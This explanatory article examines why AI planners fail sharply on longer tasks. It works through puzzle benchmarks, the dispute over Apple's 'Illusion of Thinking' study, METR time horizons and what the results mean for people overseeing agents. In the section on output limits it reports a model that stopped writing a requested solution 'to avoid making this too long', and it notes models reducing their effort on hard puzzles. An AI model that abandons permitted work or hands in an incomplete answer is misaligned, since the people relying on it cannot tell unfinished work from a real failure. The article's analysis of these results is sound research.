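# Why AI planners fail abruptly as tasks get longer, and how to oversee agents that do

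## Plans, task length and what counts as a sharp drop

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Research on it began in the 1960s with an attempt to give a wheeled robot some autonomy, and for most of the time since, planners were purpose-built search programs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt the same task from a description in plain words. Developers also let them carry out the plan by writing code, running programs and using websites. Several research groups have reported that a model that solves nearly every problem of a certain size may solve almost none that are somewhat larger. Researchers disagree about what causes this pattern, whether the tests produce it, and whether it occurs in ordinary work.

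### States, actions and plans

In the standard formulation, set out in *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), a planning problem consists of a set of facts that may or may not hold, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the full list of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (the add list) and the facts it makes false (the delete list). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when its turn comes. Plan length is the number of actions in the plan.

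*PlanBench* (2022), a test suite for language models, includes a toy problem called Blocks World that shows how this works. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a block with nothing on top of it is "clear". A planner may move only a clear block, and may put it only on the table or on another clear block. Moving a block onto another deletes the fact about where the block was and the fact that its new support is clear. It adds the block's new position and the fact that any block it was sitting on is now clear. In a simple example, C starts on A, A and B start on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

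| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear |
| Move C to the table | A, B and C on the table; all three clear |
| Move B onto C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear |
| Move A onto B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear |

The plan has length three, and no shorter one exists, because each block has to move at least once. The order matters. A planner that goes straight for "A on B" will put C on the table and A on B, but it then has to take A off again to meet the other half of the goal, which brings the total to five actions. A planner that starts with "move A onto B" fails, because C is still on A and the move is illegal. Checking a plan is mechanical, and one illegal move makes the whole plan fail. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024), a study of prompting methods for planning, describes a checker that follows the actions in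 order, tests each one's preconditions and checks whether the final state meets the goal.

Finding a plan is harder than checking one because the possibilities multiply. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, but ten can be arranged in almost 59 million. Aiello and Georgievski give a freight example in which 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations yield 45 million versions of one action, "load". These examples are from classical planning, the easy kind, in which the planner knows the complete state, every action has one certain result and nothing changes unless the planner changes it. None of these conditions holds for a language model repairing a large piece of software.

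### Writing out a plan and acting step by step

A language model used as a planner can write its entire plan in one output, which a checker then runs. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models this way in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using a simulator to check each move in the finished list. The model gets no feedback about illegal moves while it writes, so it has to keep track of the changing state itself.

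An agent takes an action, sees the result and then chooses its next action. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built an agent that keeps a written record of the state. One call to the model reads the record and picks an action, a simulator executes it, and a second call updates the record based on the result. Feedback can help an agent notice and repair an error, but only after the error has affected the world, which matters more when the agent has deleted a database than when it has misplaced a toy block. A model can also work one step at a time without feedback. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict a puzzle's next state and fed each prediction back in as the next input, without ever supplying the true state. After a wrong prediction, the model therefore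 kept planning as if that prediction were correct.

Finding a plan also differs from carrying out a known one. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that recurs throughout this literature, illustrates the difference. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The recipe is short: move the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, five need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

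Solving the Tower of Hanoi requires finding the algorithm and then carrying out many moves correctly. To separate these two abilities, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt. The models, all from early 2025 or before, still failed at about the same number of disks, so not knowing the algorithm was not the main obstacle for those models on that puzzle.

Plan length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises this objection to the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, noting that each Hanoi move is trivial to choose, while Blocks World needs far fewer moves but offers many choices at each one. The Apple results support this objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, solved the 31-move Hanoi almost perfectly but failed an 11-move puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Shojaee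 and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few such river puzzles in training, and they compare sizes only within a puzzle. Later comparisons of "long" and "short" plans should do the same.

### The success curve and its axis

A success curve plots the probability of completing a whole task against the task's length, or against another measure of load such as the number of objects to track. A sharp drop is a fall from mostly succeeding to mostly failing over a small change in length or load. This definition depends on the choice of axis, which determines what counts as a small change.

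The experiments usually vary puzzle size, which affects plan length differently in each puzzle. According to Mannem and colleagues, the length of the best plan grows in proportion to the number of blocks in Blocks World, as (n + 1)² − 1 in Checkers Jumping (a puzzle about swapping two rows of n checkers along a line), and as 2^n − 1 in the Tower of Hanoi. Going from size seven to size eight adds about one move in Blocks World, but lengthens the checkers plan from 63 moves to 80 and the Hanoi plan from 127 to 255.

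Suppose a planner has a 99% chance of getting each Hanoi move right, regardless of the puzzle's length or any earlier moves, and cannot recover from an error. Its chance of finishing a puzzle that takes n moves is 0.99ⁿ.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The success rate falls gradually when plotted against moves, with each extra move lowering it by at most one percentage point. Plotting it against disks makes the decline look much like a sharp drop between five and eight disks, although the planner itself does not change at seven. The fall from 90% to 10% takes about 220 moves, or four and a half disks.

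Studies of realistic work mostly use a third axis, the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times human experts on each task, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run alone; agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.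 That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

*METR Time Horizons*, a guide to the data by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the curve is plotted against the logarithm of human time. Equal distances on the axis represent equal multiples, so the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The imaginary planner's fall from 90% to 10% covers a 22-fold increase in task length.

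Equal steps in the logarithm of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. An agent's success rate could therefore hold steady as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes and then start to fall on longer tasks, without any change in the agent.

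The score on the vertical axis can also mislead. Whole-task success is all or nothing, so it can change abruptly even when the underlying performance changes smoothly. This point comes from a dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of those cases but not all, since sharp transitions have also been seen in continuous measures. For plans, a natural continuous measure to use alongside whole-task success is the number of correct moves before the first error.

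### Three tests for a reported drop

A report of a sharp drop is credible if the measurements are closely spaced, each point has enough runs, and the fall is steeper than it would be if errors compounded at a steady rate.

Widely spaced measurements can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. Song and Cai's main experiment tested an agent with 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts to track. In their clearest environment, their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded every time with 5 facts and never with 20 or more. Those results alone would place the boundary only somewhere between 5 and 20, a fourfold range. Song and Cai then ran a finer scan and placed it near 14.

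Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate in a sample of 25 will commonly fall between 30% and 70%, and the measured rates at two neighbouring sizes can easily differ by 20 points even when the true rates are identical. With 100 runs per setting, as in Song and Cai's main grid, the common range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Song and Cai also account for this uncertainty by counting a drop between neighbouring settings only if a statistical test shows, at the 1% level, that the true fall exceeds 30 percentage points. A fall from near 100% to near zero is visible even with 25 samples, so the smaller sample mainly makes it harder to tell where the drop occurs and how steep it is.

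Runs should also cover many different tasks, because repeating one task shows only how the agent does on that task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% average there does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task. Similarly, a smooth average curve could combine many abrupt ones that drop at different task lengths.

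The comparison with compounding is the most demanding test, and it can be made exact when the axis is plan length. If errors occur at a constant rate and are always fatal, doubling the length of a plan squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. Squaring can lower success by at most 25 percentage points. One more disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the plan, so steady compounding could explain a fall from 50% to 27% between neighbouring sizes, but not one from 90% to 20%. If the measurements skip a size, the plan quadruples and the same process can lower success by as much as 47 points.

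Song and Cai's threshold of 30 points does not by itself rule out accumulating errors as the cause of a sharp drop. They reason that accumulating errors should produce a relatively gradual decline, but they varied how much the agent had to track, not how many steps it took, and tracking more may make each step slightly less reliable. Over 40 steps, the limit in their main experiment, a step accuracy of 99% gives 67% success and a step accuracy of 95% gives 13%, a drop of 54 points. Ruling out this explanation requires measuring the individual steps as well as the final outcome.

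A sharp drop must also start from a high success rate. Mannem and colleagues trained two small models on Blocks World problems with up to seven blocks, then tested them on larger ones. The T5 model solved 84% of problems with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten. The GPT-2 model fell to zero, which the paper calls an abrupt collapse. But that model had solved only 21 to 25% of the smaller problems held back for testing. Since it was already failing most of those, its fall to zero is not a sharp drop in the sense used here.

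### Why an overseer cares

Someone who supervises an agent usually has to decide from its past work whether to give it a longer task. Suppose the agent has completed 50 out of 50 short tasks. Its true success rate on such tasks could still be about 94%. If errors compound steadily, the supervisor can calculate that this rate would fall to roughly 55% on tasks ten times as long. But if reliability drops steeply somewhere beyond the lengths already tried, the 50 successes give no lower bound on the success rate for longer tasks, and neither would 500 successes on short tasks.

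In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) warns that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. Its original study had 170 tasks in total. There is therefore the least data on the part of the success curve that matters most for delegation, where success first falls below near-certainty.

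## The claim that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles, and the reply that the tests caused it

The best-known evidence that AI planners fail abruptly as tasks get longer is a puzzle study that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released in June 2025. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working, usually called thinking, before they answer. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the study, and critics soon replied that the tests themselves had caused the failures. The critics were right about part of one puzzle and had a fair complaint about the scoring, but their main explanation does not fit the Tower of Hanoi results.

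### The case for a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Reasoning models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants scored higher in 2025. This may be because the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. With puzzles, researchers can raise the difficulty without changing the rules.

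The study used the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents, one per actor, must cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, a non-reasoning model that shares its base. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Answers could be up to 64,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write).

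The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking helped, and the gap widened as the puzzles grew. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero, so thinking had only postponed the failure. Reasoning models spend far more tokens per answer, which could make the comparison unfair. Shojaee and colleagues therefore also gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, letting the models without thinking make more attempts and counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. The same three regimes appeared.

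The amount of thinking grew with puzzle size at first, but unexpectedly began to shrink near the size at which accuracy reached zero, even though most answers were still far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the decline as a limit on how much a model can gain from thinking for longer.

They also examined the solutions that Claude tried while thinking. With one to four disks in the Tower of Hanoi, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts were somewhat more likely to be correct than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any point. Putting an algorithm for Checkers Jumping in the prompt did not move the point of failure, and the same was true for the Tower of Hanoi.

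The position of the first wrong move differed greatly between puzzles. The figures below are typical values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

| Puzzle | Moves needed | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | about the 4th |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | about the 40th to 50th |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | about the 100th |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | sometimes before the 50th |

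The number of possible positions does not explain the contrast. Eight disks have 3⁸ = 6,561 legal positions on three pegs. In River Crossing with three pairs, each of the six people and the boat is on one of two banks, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 positions, many of them forbidden. Yet Claude made around ten times as many correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. It also sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10, although the same procedure solves both. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that models do not apply one consistent procedure across sizes, and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

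The evidence for that conclusion is narrow. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is always the same problem, and the Blocks World puzzles followed one fixed pattern of starting and finishing stacks. The 25 samples at each size were therefore repeated attempts at one problem, so they cannot show how a model would do on other problems of the same length.

### Did the models run out of room?

The most prominent reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also objected to plan length as a measure of difficulty. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. The comment's central argument changed between its first version and its latest revision.

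The first version assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves so far at every step of its reasoning. At ten tokens per move, a puzzle of M moves would then need 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens, which grows with the square of the plan length. Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles, models go straight to the final list, which needs only about 10 × M tokens. The revised version adopts this correction.

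| Disks | Moves | Tokens under the first assumption | Tokens for the final list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 20,160 | 630 |
| 7 | 127 | 81,280 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 326,400 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 84 million | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 336 million | 81,910 |

Under the first assumption, the 64,000-token budget runs out at seven disks, close to where accuracy fell, so the output limit seems to fully explain the drop. Under the corrected assumption, the budget doesn't run out until 13 disks, and the final list of moves for eight disks uses about 4% of it. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit.

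The revised argument is that models stop early of their own accord. In a replication that a user posted on Twitter, a model described the pattern of moves and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". An automatic checker counts such an answer as a failure, just as it would an illegal move, although the model might have been able to continue. Lawsen concludes that the scoring did not distinguish unwillingness to write everything out from inability to solve the puzzle. The complaint about scoring is sound, because someone who relies on an agent will want to know whether it made a mistake or left the job unfinished, since the remedies differ.

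Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to the revised paper, "Response to Main Criticisms". They removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the output limit could matter, and pointed to the position of the first error. With eight disks, the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that makes an illegal move at that point has not simply shortened its answer. Settling the dispute would require knowing the share of failed answers in which every move was legal until the list stopped.

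*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation more directly by rerunning the Tower of Hanoi in pieces with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request asked for a fixed number of moves from the position the model had last reached. No single answer had to be long, so the model had little reason to abbreviate. Over ten runs at each size from three to ten disks, success still fell as the puzzle grew, and the model failed consistently from around eight disks. In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns and did worse. They had trouble from four disks onward and often moved disks legally back and forth without reaching the goal.

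Output length is therefore not the main cause of the failure at eight disks, at least for that model. Accumulating errors could still be a cause, because the model must get all 255 moves right however many requests they are spread over.

Critics also suggested that the failures might be due to chance. A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely candidates, so in a long answer it may eventually pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. It still failed with eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks and failed at nine. In Blocks World, the model did much worse without randomness. It failed with only four blocks, whereas with sampling it solved 44.1% of attempts at that size and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

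These results are evidence against unlucky draws as the main cause, but they are weak evidence for anything more. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt every time. Since each size had only one problem, a "collapse" at four blocks may be one wrong answer repeated. The test also doesn't rule out compounding errors, because a model without randomness can still make a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves. The ordinary results fit compounding quite well at the end of the curve. Going from eight disks to nine roughly doubles the length of the plan, so a constant error rate per move would reduce the success rate from 18.2% to about 3%, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample.

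### The River Crossing puzzles that had no solution

The critics' most damaging point concerned River Crossing. In the original tests the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the condition for a solution to exist. With N pairs and a boat that holds k people, where k is at least two, the puzzle is solvable if and only if

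k ≥ 4, or N ≤ 2k − 1.

A boat for two can carry at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five, so six pairs cannot cross with a boat for three. Apple had included such cases and scored every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen noted that a model would have scored zero even if it correctly stated that there was no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain in an appendix that these sizes need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they do not say outright that the removed cases were impossible. They also point out, fairly, that the models had mostly failed already at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Removing the impossible cases therefore does not change the reported point of failure.

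Among the solvable puzzles in the rerun, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with those that used a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The model used the most tokens on these, and its success rate was lowest with five pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends more on how few valid solutions a puzzle has than on its size.

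Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs is easier than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Each actor always stays with the right agent, so no crossing can break the rule. Each round trip takes one more pair across, so N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. A model that finds this routine only has to repeat it with different names. The success shows that a model can produce a plan of nearly 200 moves, but it is little evidence that a model can produce plans that require a search at each stage.

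*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also makes a mistake in its discussion. It describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier than those with exactly five because they have more solutions, but by the condition stated earlier in the paper, they have none. The mistake doesn't affect the difficulty measured at four and five pairs, but the claim that puzzles become easier again beyond five pairs holds only if the boat also gets larger.

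### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models for a short program in Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, yet the models produced correct programs in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without figures and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. He argues that the models' reasoning was intact and that only the demand for a full list of moves had hidden it.

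Apple's own Hanoi experiment, in which supplying the algorithm did not help, suggests the same thing. A model can write down the Hanoi algorithm and still be unable to follow it by hand for 255 moves. The two sides disagree about which of these abilities counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see their working. In practice, much depends on whether an agent may run the programs it writes, a question covered in a later section.

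The corresponding experiment with Checkers Jumping is weaker than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues added it to meet the objection that models already know the Hanoi algorithm, so a reminder could not help them. But the algorithm they supplied for Checkers Jumping is a search, which tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that followed it faithfully might have to work through many dead ends before finding the solution, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about whether it can carry out a fixed series of steps. The Hanoi experiment is a cleaner test of that. The later section on individual steps discusses why models go wrong while following a known algorithm.

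Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checker accepted any valid one. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal gives a valid plan in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to do it in time that grows only moderately with the number of blocks. Models that took the instruction literally may have attempted a harder task than the one Apple scored. The revised appendix prints the prompt without the word "minimum". This mismatch could explain some of the Blocks World failures, but not those in the Tower of Hanoi, where the standard procedure already gives the shortest solution.

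Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw effort shrink in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They warn that the total number of tokens is misleading, because a run that fails early ends early. The average per request avoids this problem, and it also fell once the puzzle was beyond the model. The reason for the drop is less clear. Lawsen interprets it as the model saving space, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues as an implicit recognition that the task is too hard, and Apple as a limit on reasoning. We can't tell which interpretation is right from token counts alone. In the experiment with two copies, token use stayed high on the large puzzles and the results were worse, so a shortage of effort was not the only obstacle.

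Apple's study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Several reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could state the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out beyond about eight disks, and a lack of output space was not the reason. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are invalid, and only certain models failed at three pairs. The data do not establish a fundamental barrier or show that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls more steeply than compounding errors would produce.

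### Newer models on the same puzzles

In an April 2026 retest, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tried six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. The six ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, to later models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each puzzle had five or more levels of difficulty.

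The newer models got further, but none mastered every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable, while the other four often failed from the second level onward. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest in Checkers Jumping, but every model had failed by the fifth or sixth level. Averaged over all models and puzzles, performance fell most steeply between levels three and four.

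The study separates two kinds of failure that Apple's scoring had combined. A "fail" is a complete answer that breaks a rule, and a "collapse" is an attempt that produces no complete, readable solution within the model's token budget. GPT-5 Pro succeeded on about 80% of all tasks and almost never collapsed, so nearly all its failures were wrong answers, which early stopping cannot explain. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, collapses made up nearly half of all outcomes. Lawsen's objection therefore matters a good deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

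Utsho and colleagues say the overall pattern resembles a phase transition, an abrupt change at a critical value. Their method cannot establish this, because they define the threshold as the point where the success curve falls most steeply, and even a gradually falling curve has such a point. They also propose that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that only pattern matching would break down abruptly. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the step accuracy to the power 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks, so the curve looks steep when plotted against the number of disks, even though errors compound at a constant rate per step.

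The most recent evidence comes from *MindTopo* (2026), a September benchmark that tests reasoning and planning about topological relations such as enclosure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning score of all the models tested, averaging 50%. It scored 82% on the easy level, where people scored 99.9%. Performance therefore still falls with difficulty in a model well over a year newer than those Apple tested. But *MindTopo* does not use Apple's puzzles, so we cannot tell from its scores how many disks GPT-6 Astra could manage.

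### Comparisons with classical planners

Classical planners, which are search programs built for planning, provide another point of comparison. Unlike a language model, they can guarantee that any plan they return is valid. They usually take a problem written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the objects, actions, starting state and goal in a standard form.

In mid-2025, language models were clearly behind classical planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems from past planning competitions, such as running a lift and mixing drinks with a robot barman. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and OpenAI's o1 did best, each solving 63.4%. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all but two of the problems with a ten-minute limit per problem. The language models did well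 on problems with blocks and lifts but struggled with the barman and with a robot tidying a house, where a planner has to manage tools and obstacles.

The gap then closed quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its current revision includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The paper compared them with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes per task: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

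Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to test whether the language models relied on familiar words. A classical planner does not use the meaning of names, so its results stay the same.

| Planner | Tasks solved, of 360 | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
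| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, and it used far more computing power. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. The improvement in language models over time is more important than this small lead, since GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-5 matched LAMA.

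Gemini 3.1 Pro did more than recall known problems by name. Its written reasoning showed that, even with random names, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, but never the other four. If recall explained its success, the random names should have hurt it most in the domains it did not recognise, but they led it to solve seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains.

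These tasks are far larger than the ones behind many earlier claims that language models cannot plan. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Blocks World problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Theirs have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocks World tasks, against 29 for Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers between floors. Language models can therefore produce long plans when they can follow a regular strategy. They did much worse where actions interact more closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, against 31 for Scorpion Maidu. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini solved 15 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

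Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get past about eight disks (255 moves) in the Tower of Hanoi, but it solved 28 of these Blocks World tasks, as many as LAMA did. Its failure on one puzzle was a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

Recent PlanBench scores vary widely between models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on four PlanBench problem sets in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. One was Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocks World but renames the objects and the facts about them (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of the problems in each set, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%.

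GPT-5.4's low scores probably reflect the set-up more than the model's abilities. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged 77% on the same four sets, against 28% for GPT-5.4. A difference in how much reasoning each model did by default could explain why the smaller one did better. The scoring may also have contributed, because La Malfa and colleagues had a language model judge whether each plan matched a reference solution, and it may reject valid plans that differ from the reference. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL for a classical planner, it scored 90% on one set and 100% on the other three.

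Even Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, left 126 of the 360 competition tasks unsolved. But when a classical planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, so its user knows it has failed. A language model may instead return a complete and plausible plan that contains an illegal move, and someone has to check the plan to find the error.

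## The view that small errors compound

One illegal move spoils a plan, so even a planner that rarely makes mistakes will fail at most plans if they are long enough. This is the simplest explanation for failure on long tasks, because the planner does not have to change as the task grows. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the argument about language models in 2023. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model that has a 1% chance of error on each token. The model gets all 100 tokens of a 100-token text right only about 37% of the time, and the chance shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

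### From step accuracy to task length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies the argument to the steps of a task and makes its assumptions explicit. The argument assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that the planner never repairs one, so any error ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and the chance of completing t steps is p^t.

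The horizon H is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. At that length p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a step accuracy of 99%, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. When the error rate 1 − p is small, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A planner that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long.

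In the Tower of Hanoi, this steady process can look like a collapse, as it did for the 99% planner in the first section. The planner below gets 999 out of 1,000 moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Going from eight disks to twelve makes the plan 16 times as long and reduces success from 77% to 2%, even though the accuracy of each step stays the same.

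Measuring task length in disks also understates improvement, so a far more reliable model would appear to fail just as abruptly, only slightly later. This planner makes a tenth as many errors as the 99% planner, but its 50% point is only about three disks further on, because three extra disks already make the plan about eight times as long.

The same planner's success rate falls along a different curve in other puzzles. Mannem and colleagues work through an example with an error rate of 5% per step and puzzles of size ten. The planner succeeds 60% of the time in Blocks World if each block has to move only once, 0.2% of the time in Checkers Jumping, which needs 120 moves, and almost never in the Tower of Hanoi. A gradual decline in one puzzle and a collapse in another are therefore not evidence of two different weaknesses.

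### Why abilities can also appear suddenly

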